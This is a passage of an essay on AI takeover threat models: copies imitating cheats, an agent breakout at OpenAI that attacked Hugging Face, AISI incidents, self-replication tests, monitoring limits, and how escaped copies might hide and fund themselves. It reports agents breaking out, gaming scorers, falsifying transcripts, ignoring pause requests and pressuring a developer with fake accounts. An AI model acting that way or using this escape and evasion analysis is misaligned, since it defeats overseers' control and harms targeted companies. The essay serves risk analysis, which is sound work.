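The experiments are strong evidence that tests on one copy can badly underestimate what a group will do. They also weaken the idea that identical weights guarantee identical behavior, since the agents behaved very differently depending on what they had seen. This is reassuring for someone worried about a revolt, because copies do not all carry the same fixed plan into every situation. It is also alarming, because a small change in their surroundings can change the behavior of nearly all of them at once.

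However, the agents broke a rule to finish the task people had given them, most often when the system seemed to approve, which is different from a revolt. They had no common aim, did not plan together and gave up nothing by cheating. Agents in a revolt would have to act against people's clear disapproval and risk being shut down. The habit was also easily lost. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if it stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. A fresh agent that took over with only the first one's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated.

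Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another study found an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Still, misconduct that spreads easily among copies of one model may stop when it reaches another developer's agents, if those agents refuse to join in and instead report what they find.

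Hostile AIs might use this kind of imitation without persuading anyone to join them. An AI that controlled a shared record could mark a dangerous shortcut as approved, and thousands of otherwise well-behaved copies might follow it without knowing about the plan they were helping. This would help weaken a company's security, but it would be much less useful in an open fight, where people would be telling the same copies to stop.

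### Whether other AIs would defend people

The balance-of-power objection is that even if Karnofsky's numbers are right, the copies would not all be on one side. Many companies and governments will have human-level AI, so if some AIs attacked, others could help to stop them. If a tenth of 300 million copies remained loyal, people would still have 30 million skilled defenders, as well as control of the power stations and buildings.

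Vaid's AI reviewer gives the objection some support. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents whose cheating it caught, so copies of a model that often cheats as a worker can be excellent at spotting cheating as reviewers. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* proposes using copies against each other in this way. Its plan is to shut down every copy after a limited time and have newer copies watch the older ones, so that if some went wrong, others would notice and stop them.

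This defence works only if enough AIs stay on people's side when it matters, can recognise an attack, and have the power to act against it. Shared errors make attacks harder to recognise, because a disguise that fools one guard may fool every guard with the same weights, and perhaps those from other developers too. A plot spread over months of ordinary work is also much harder to spot than an obvious cheat in a short program. In another 2026 study that Vaid describes, agents reported a cheat to their group but had no means of stopping it from spreading.

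Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new military technology. But he argues that once AIs unite against people, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." He adds that attackers might win over AIs that were supposed to help with cybersecurity.

Karnofsky's answer to the objection assumes most of what is in dispute. A balance of power between the AIs' owners would not help if all the AIs joined one side, but the objection is that they would not all do so. For Karnofsky to be right, AIs from rival developers would need goals they could achieve better by defeating people than by defeating each other. They would also have to find one another, agree on how to share power afterwards and keep the negotiations secret from their owners. The AIs that refused to join would have to be too few, or too poorly placed,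 to prevent the attack.

His assumption could come true without much negotiation if the methods developers use tend to produce hostile aims. Developers use similar methods and data, so this may happen everywhere at once, and people would find no loyal AIs. Different developers' models make similar errors, which makes this somewhat more plausible, although giving the same wrong answer to an exam question is very different from having the same goals. The balance-of-power objection therefore depends on at least some developers making AIs that people can trust. It also depends on how many separate models there are. If three models supplied nearly all the world's copies in roughly equal shares, a hidden flaw in one model could make about a third of all copies hostile, even if there were hundreds of millions of them.

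Mennen expected a world of many competing AIs. This would require that progress be slow enough for rivals to keep up and that no alliance of AIs pull far ahead of the rest. It would be difficult for any one AI to rule such a world, but people might still not be safe. They could be in the position of a small country between two evenly matched great powers, which can ruin it or agree to divide it.

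Small countries also survive because a stronger one finds them useful. If AIs were near human level, people would have a lot to offer those that took their side, including chips, factories and legal authority, and rival AIs might compete for their support. That would help for as long as AIs needed those things from people. But people would depend on the AIs defending them. To stop a fast attack, people would have to let loyal AIs shut down other systems without permission, and perhaps give them control of weapons. If people had misjudged which AIs were loyal, they would have given attackers the powers needed for an attack.

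## Whether copies could slip out of supervision

Companies already need AI to supervise AI, so people would depend on loyal AIs long before any attack. A breakout takes only a few copies, but running more copies makes one more likely, because each copy is another chance for something to go wrong. Running more copies also leaves people with far more text to check.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Reading each day's output at the speed of human thought would take about 80 million people. Epoch puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. If all of them read instead of doing their jobs, they would see about one token in 8,000.

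Human-level AI would make this much worse. GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a day's programming. If each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies wrote that much in a day, checking it all would take 1 to 10 billion readers, and the world has about 5 billion people of working age.

Companies supervise employees without reading their every thought. With AI agents, a company can check finished work and read a random sample of the rest, but sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If 100 out of a billion transcripts (the records of what agents read, write and do) contain signs of a breakout, readers who check a random 1% have a 37% chance of missing all 100. Reading even 1% of the transcripts at OpenAI's volume would take 800,000 people.

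AI therefore has to do most of the watching, and it can do so fairly cheaply. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth as much per token to read as to write, so having the same model read all its output once would raise a company's bill by about 20%. Companies can save more by using a simple program to select what the model reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that the company's models had reached the internet. The first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

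A watcher built from the same model may share the faults of the copies it watches. It can still recognise an obvious offence. Vaid's AI reviewer, for example, caught nearly every cheat by agents running on its own model. Shared faults matter more when the offence is subtle or the watcher has its own reasons not to report it. A company could use another developer's model instead, but models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, and few companies would want a rival's model reading their secrets.

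### METR's assessments of the AI companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including each model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The companies also shared unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards.

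METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

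To test whether a model could evade monitoring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately with that access. The best models of early 2026 could not reason at length without writing it down, so a real model would have had to plan where monitors could read it. This protection could disappear if developers build models that reason without words, or if models learn to write misleading reasoning.

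METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from its assessment without the public knowing, and that the companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with them, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its conclusions. But the companies could not veto the report, which made it more independent than METR's earlier work with them.

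In October 2026, METR staff assessed part of Anthropic's latest report on its own risks (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess, in agreement with Anthropic, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

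Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern, first claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It considers severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, but says only that people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The October review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it redacted nothing.

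Both assessments are moderately reassuring about 2026 models, but much less so about human-level AI. A system that could do any remote job would have the judgement and stealth that METR found those models lacked. Companies would then have to rely on their monitoring and on having trained the model well, the two protections METR had less confidence in.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Two months after METR published its report, agents at OpenAI broke out during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it left out many of the safeguards it uses on its customers' models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet.

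OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. But the agents rarely gave up. They turned an internal service for distributing software into a message board, got onto the internet and looked for ways to pass. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

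OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded some private data and code.

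The agents were trying to get a passing grade. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

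They also coordinated better than one might expect from the laboratory experiments on teams of agents. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Others specialised in searching for credentials or flaws, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But the agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to join after reading the board, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. By the afternoon of 11 July, though, the vast majority of those using the board were taking part in the attack. At least one carried on after writing that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

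The table gives the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They decide that they need not stop the test. |
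| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and starts to repair it, which also clears the board. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing. Agents build a new board and reach the internet again. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was behind it. |
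| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its agents' part in the attack. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

According to the dates in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems about two days after the agents got in. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, 12 days after they had regained internet access and 69 days after the first note. By then, some agents had also attacked OpenAI and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply, partly because many agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons the outside investigators could not establish.

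According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped to raise the alarm and then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The attackers had not been held back in this way, because OpenAI had turned off similar protections for them.

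OpenAI says it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Staff also traced the 27 June alert to the message board and let the test continue, which makes it hard to be confident in monitoring.

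Better detection would have achieved little unless whoever received the alerts understood how serious they were and had the authority to act.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. The agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they concentrated on the final week. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the account of the missed warnings and the later response comes from OpenAI alone.

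OpenAI could end the incident because the models were running on computers it controlled, but finding them all still took several days. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, yet on 29 July the company found another version still in use. Agents running on a different unreleased model had also found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So one group of agents can continue another's breakout without any agreement between them.

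### Whether faulty tests were to blame

Anthropic's models also reached real systems without permission during hacking tests. The company reported three such incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests.

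This explanation accounts for a good deal. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is imaginary is mistaken about its surroundings and has not necessarily defied anyone. The explanation is less reassuring about supervision, because the fourth incident took place in January and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access.

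Agents took unsanctioned actions in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and a faulty set-up does not explain them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

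XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a case in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the agents' attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. But AISI also saw signs of possible deception and had not expected behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

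The OpenAI incident falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI had set impossible tasks by accident and left its monitors off, but the agents got out by finding unknown flaws, and some recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. Better-designed tests would have given the agents much less reason to escape, but would not have reduced their ability to do so.

All these incidents happened during hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs. If safeguards cut this 100-fold, to 0.08%, 300 million similar runs would still produce about 250,000 with unsanctioned actions. The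 real figure should be far lower, because very few copies would face such a test. Still, the rate would have to be extremely low for 300 million copies to produce no breakouts at all.

Newer models have behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum describes two possible explanations: training has improved, or the models notice when they are being tested. If they do notice, a good result could mean only that the model recognised the test, and supervisors would learn less from each new round.

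### Copies that make more copies

The agents at OpenAI broke out without copying themselves to other machines. A model that could copy itself this way would be harder to stop, because people would have to find and disable every copy. Researchers have tested this ability mainly on targets they set up for the tests.

Early studies tested only parts of the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2025. RepliBench divided replication into smaller skills, such as obtaining resources and setting up a model on a new computer. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a fairly low standard, since a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts would meet it. RepliBench also did not test all the steps in sequence. In the other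 study, Pan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's open Qwen family direct access to a second machine. It copied itself there in 70% of attempts.

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade added the missing step of breaking into the second machine. They told each agent to hack a server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests. The table shows results on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused.

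| Model | Size or release date | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion weights | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion weights | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
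| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. They could install a model on a hacked server, but they did not have to steal their own weights from the company that guards them. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Such refusals protect people only if nobody has trained the model to stop refusing.

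The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy spread to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

One successful chain does not show that copies would spread reliably. In a separate series of tests with the 122-billion-weight Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each step allowed only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. But a copy could keep trying. The average number of new copies that each one makes is

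R = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

The population grows if R is above 1. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself, which would not take long if there were enough suitable targets.

Suitable targets would be hard to find. Each of Palisade's servers had one easily exploited flaw, no other defences, and a powerful AI chip. Most servers on the internet have no such chip, and the owners of those that do have good reason to protect them. The model was also small enough to run on one chip. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights to produce each token, and it could have more in total. A human-level model at least that large would need bigger machines and take longer to copy.

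AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules, even as models get better at it. Anthropic's policy at first treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. One argument for this is that a model that can copy itself but cannot keep its copies running is not very dangerous. But under these rules, getting better at replication alone would not oblige either company to hold a model back.

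### Ability and inclination

Palisade measured only whether models could replicate when told to. A few earlier experiments looked at whether models would choose to. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that people planned to replace them. In both cases, researchers had designed the situation to bring out the behaviour.

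*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how much we can learn from such experiments. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Some are mainly abilities, such as autonomous replication, while others are closer to inclinations, such as self-preservation. Three of the reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

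They rated the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. They gave deception and self-preservation the same rating, but rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because the only two studies of it pointed in opposite directions. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

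The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its low rating for replication is already out of date as a description of what models can do. Palisade's results are much stronger evidence of ability, but the targets were artificial, a weakness the reviewers found everywhere. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever fully correct this weakness for the most dangerous properties. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying model onto the internet to find out how far it spreads.

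The escapes of July 2026 partly fill that gap, because the agents acted against real companies and nobody had told them to. They are good evidence that models can break out and that some will do so under pressure, but much weaker evidence that models want to be free of human control, since OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Developers can reduce the incentive to break out for that reason by rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible.

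In June, METR wrote that it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. But in July, according to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Although they were still working towards better test scores, the access was for general use. An agent that breaks out to finish a task has little reason to hide afterwards, but one that came to value access for its own sake would have a reason to keep it.

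## Whether escaped copies could support themselves and avoid shutdown

OpenAI ended the July breakout by stopping its own machines after its staff identified which ones to stop. To persist, escaped copies would need chips that the people searching for them do not control. They would also need electricity and a building, and a way to pay for both every month without revealing their location to investigators.

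The best-known account of how escaped AI might survive on its own is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes wrote for METR in November 2024. It follows a model as it gets loose, earns money, obtains chips, spreads and resists shutdown. The three found no decisive barrier at any of these stages. But they disagreed about whether a population of rogue copies would ever reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, and METR gave the threat lower priority than others.

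Even if there is "no decisive barrier," several moderate obstacles in a row can stop most attempts. If copies had a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages, only about 3% of attempts would succeed. But a model that fails can try again if any copy survives.

### Getting loose and earning a living

A model can end up outside its developer's control if it escapes, if someone steals its weights, or if the developer publishes them. An open-weight model doesn't need to escape, because anyone can download it, remove its tendency to refuse, and tell it to support itself and make more copies. Palisade's experiments showed that such models can already copy themselves onto poorly protected servers. But the owners of those servers may notice that their machines are busy and wipe them.

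Escaped copies would need an income to keep running for long. If a chip as powerful as an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting 10,000 of them continuously would cost about $175 million a year. Covering that would require a steady business, not just a single theft.

Whether copies could earn that much depends on how many workers each chip can run. At Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5, about 15 workers share a chip, so each would have to earn only a little over $3 a day. But OpenAI probably spends about $1,200 a day running the AI that its median researcher uses. If one human-level worker cost that much to run, it would have to earn a very good professional salary to cover its own costs.

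Competition makes honest work a less promising way for escaped copies to support themselves. Once companies can sell human-level AI labour legally, they will undercut each other until the price is not far above the cost of the chips. Customers would have little reason to pay more to an anonymous supplier who offers no contract. Escaped copies would probably also pay more for chips than legal companies do, since intermediaries who ask no questions charge extra.

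Escaped copies would have an advantage only in work that legitimate companies refuse to do. Crime can be very profitable, and prison wouldn't deter an AI. But victims complain to banks and police, and every payment gives someone a chance to trace the money. A small population of copies could live on a small share of existing criminal income without attracting special attention, but a population spending hundreds of millions of dollars would be a major target for law enforcement.

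### Obtaining chips and spreading

Wijk, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, defended part of the METR argument in an online discussion among AI safety researchers. He wrote that AI agents with money would still have to acquire chips, house and maintain any they did not rent from a cloud provider, and evade whoever was looking for them. He thought human-level agents could do all of this, though many parts would be challenging.

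He thinks it would be extremely hard to keep such agents from getting any chips at all. Large numbers of untracked chips are scattered around the world in data centres and gaming computers, and many sellers barely check who their customers are. Agents could act through people they hired. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might not.

Wijk was much less confident that agents could get a large share of the world's AI chips. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over newer chips. He explicitly did not claim that they could obtain 5% of the total. At the end of 2025, 5% would have been about 800,000 H100-equivalents, 80 times the number METR's authors disagreed about.

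Growth would also take time. A population that doubled every three months would need almost seven doublings, or about 20 months, to get from 100 chips to 10,000. At the rate Epoch AI has estimated, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score would fall about 70-fold over the same period. Escaped copies could use any efficiency improvements that researchers published, but so could their legal competitors, who would be selling the same ability for a small fraction of the original price.

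### What 10,000 chips would support

At Epoch AI's median estimate of 15 workers per chip, 10,000 chips would hold about 150,000 workers. Epoch's 90% interval gives a range of about 8,000 to 6 million.

A hostile organisation with 150,000 skilled members who never slept or resigned would be formidable, and larger than most intelligence agencies. But it would have only one member for every 2,000 copies in Karnofsky's estimate, and would use about 0.06% of the AI computing power the world had at the end of 2025.

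The figure is also for workers at GPT-5's level doing tasks that GPT-5 can do. If human-level AI cost $1,200 per worker per day, each worker would occupy about 25 chips at the rental price above, and 10,000 chips would support only 400 workers. This is the pessimistic end of the range for the AIs, but it shows how much their prospects depend on running costs. An AI company can wait for expensive models to become cheaper, but escaped copies would have to cover their running costs from the start.

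Some of the escaped copies would have to spend all their time on survival. They would have to earn money, hire people to repair machines, manage accomplices and watch for investigators. A company does nearly all of this work for its own AI agents.

### Why scattered hardware does worse

OpenAI gets its 15 workers per chip from well-run data centres, where very fast connections link matching chips. Escaped copies might have to use whatever hardware they could rent, buy or steal.

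Memory is an immediate problem, because the weights of a leading model don't fit on one chip. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model when Epoch AI analysed it in May 2026. It has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes seven just to hold the model. A standard server with eight H100s would have about 140 gigabytes left over.

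Each copy needs some of this spare memory to store a record of what it has read. By Epoch's figures, the record takes up about 35 kilobytes per token. If each copy kept a record of 25,000 tokens, the server could hold records for about 160 copies at once. If each kept 128,000, as it might in a long project, the server could hold about 30. These are upper limits, since the server also needs memory for other things.

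A single eight-chip server can run a capable open model. It would draw roughly 11 kilowatts, including cooling, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Such a server is easy to hide. Racks of 72 linked chips can run far more copies, but they are expensive, need special cooling, and go mainly to big customers that the manufacturer knows.

A larger model would need several servers. Wijk roughly estimated what would happen if a model of around 10 trillion weights were divided among 20 servers with eight H100s each. Each server would hold some of the model's layers, do its part of the calculation for each token, and pass about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to the next server. A connection carrying one gigabyte a second could handle at most 30,000 tokens a second, which Wijk halved to allow for waste. At that rate, the servers would reach 20 to 25% of their rated speed,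 which is normal for running language models. He called such a connection borderline but thought it would probably work.

At 15,000 tokens a second, those 160 chips would generate about 1.3 billion tokens a day. If a day's work took 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as it did for GPT-5 on METR's programming tasks, that would be enough for 160 to 1,600 workers. Connections fast enough for this are ordinary in data centres, but not in homes. With an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, the same chips could generate at most 76 tokens a second, enough for about eight workers at best.

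Distance would also slow each copy down. Every token has to pass through all 20 servers in order before the model can start on the next. If the servers were in different cities and each step took a twentieth of a second, a copy would write one token a second and need more than nine days to write 800,000. Drafting several tokens at once would help somewhat, and many copies could share the chain, but none of them could react quickly to a police raid or a failed payment.

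Escaped copies would also lose access to stolen chips once the owners noticed. A chip that can run a leading model is valuable, so its owner has good reason to check what it is doing. Owners will have even more reason if Epoch is right that demand for tokens is outgrowing supply and will push up prices. Criminals have traditionally taken over neglected machines, but these are mostly old office computers and household devices, which cannot run such models.

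Escaped copies could run a smaller model instead. The one that spread from Canada to India in Palisade's test needed only one chip. Small models keep improving, and a model as capable as a skilled person may eventually run on a home computer, which would make it much easier for escaped copies to persist. But by then, AI companies would presumably be running far more capable models in their data centres, and people could use those to look for the escaped copies.

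### Falling behind

Developers release better models every few months, so an escaped copy would soon be outdated. It could try to keep up by training a successor, but 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat the largest publicly known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, even if they were all in one building and did nothing else. Scattered chips would take much longer.

Stealing a newer model or downloading an open one would be cheaper than training a successor. If the escaped AI were good enough at hacking, it might steal the leading companies' weights whenever it needed to, so its small number of chips would matter less. But as with any successor, it could not be sure that the new model shared its aims.

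Falling behind newer AI would hurt an escaped copy's chances of surviving less than its chances of overpowering people. A criminal gang can survive without the best technology, as long as it has enough to stay ahead of the investigators assigned to it. But the investigators pursuing an escaped copy would have better AI every year, and companies would be using AI to find and fix old security flaws. Methods that kept the copy safe in its first month might stop working within a year.

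If governments imposed a worldwide slowdown that stopped companies from building better models, escaped copies would no longer fall behind, and they alone would be free to ignore the rules. The slowdown would be easier to enforce against companies with known addresses than against fugitive copies. But the copies would still have few chips, and governments that could enforce a slowdown could probably also restrict sales of computing power.

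### The dispute over complete shutdown

Researchers disagree about whether any of this would stop a determined AI, partly because they have different goals in mind. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that AI able to copy itself and adapt in the wild could bring humanity to a point of no return. In his view, people would have to destroy every copy, because one survivor could spread again. Competition between copies would also favour those best at surviving, whatever their developers had intended. He wanted a non-proliferation treaty before such systems existed.

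Critics replied that an escaped AI near human level would be stuck on the margins of society. It would have to hide constantly while trying to keep pace with companies that had vastly more computing power, and if it grew rich, it would also have to fool the police and tax authorities. The critics worried more about the millions of copies that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks, because those copies would already have good hardware and trusted positions without needing to hide.

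Wijk took a position between the two. He argued that rogue AIs of roughly human level might survive even a determined worldwide attempt to eliminate them. He imagined them as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived expensive campaigns against them. But he did not think this ability alone would let them take over or even do significant damage. They would probably also need much greater abilities, many more resources, or important positions, such as in the armed forces. Nor did he call self-replication by rather limited agents a key threat for researchers to concentrate on. This helps explain why METR put other dangers first even though it found no decisive barrier.

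A simple calculation supports Wijk's view that escaped copies could survive. Suppose 10,000 chips were divided equally among 100 cells. Each cell would draw about 140 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets, so its electricity use would not look unusual. If investigators had a 95% chance of finding each cell within a year, and each search was independent, there would still be a 99% chance that at least one cell survived the year. On average, five cells would survive, with 500 chips between them.

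Copies of one model would have difficulty keeping those searches independent, because they would tend to choose similar hiding places, suppliers and payment methods, and make similar mistakes. Investigators who caught one cell could study its records, or run the same model themselves and ask how it would hide. If every cell made the same mistake, investigators could find the hundredth about as easily as the second. Wijk's argument depends on the cells having enough labour to develop methods that differ from each other, and small cells might not have enough.

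Another participant in the discussion pointed out that more labour makes the AIs easier to detect, and thought that stopping them from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. This seems partly right, because a population of AIs can't become large without becoming visible. Both sides could be right about populations of different sizes. A few hundred chips might stay hidden for years, but a network large enough to do the work of a major company would leave traces through its suppliers, accomplices and electricity bills.

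Destroying every copy of the weights is harder still. A 500-gigabyte file fits on a cheap portable drive and uses no electricity in storage. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people have the file legally. But stored weights do nothing until a person or another program loads them onto chips, so police could reasonably aim to keep the number of running copies small without proving that no file remained.

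Wijk suggested that if an AI clearly could not do the security work needed to avoid an easy shutdown, this would be fairly strong evidence that it would not be dangerous if it escaped and operated on its own. Another participant objected that such an AI might still cause serious harm with the access its developer gave it, and Wijk agreed that he had put the claim too broadly.

### What a worldwide shutdown would cost

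If police work failed, governments might consider measures against all the machines where copies could be hiding. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND, an American research organisation. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. The AI he assumed was much more dangerous than a few hidden cells. It was spread around the world, was about to cause a catastrophe, and could survive without people to maintain its machines.

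The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But the pulse from each explosion would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

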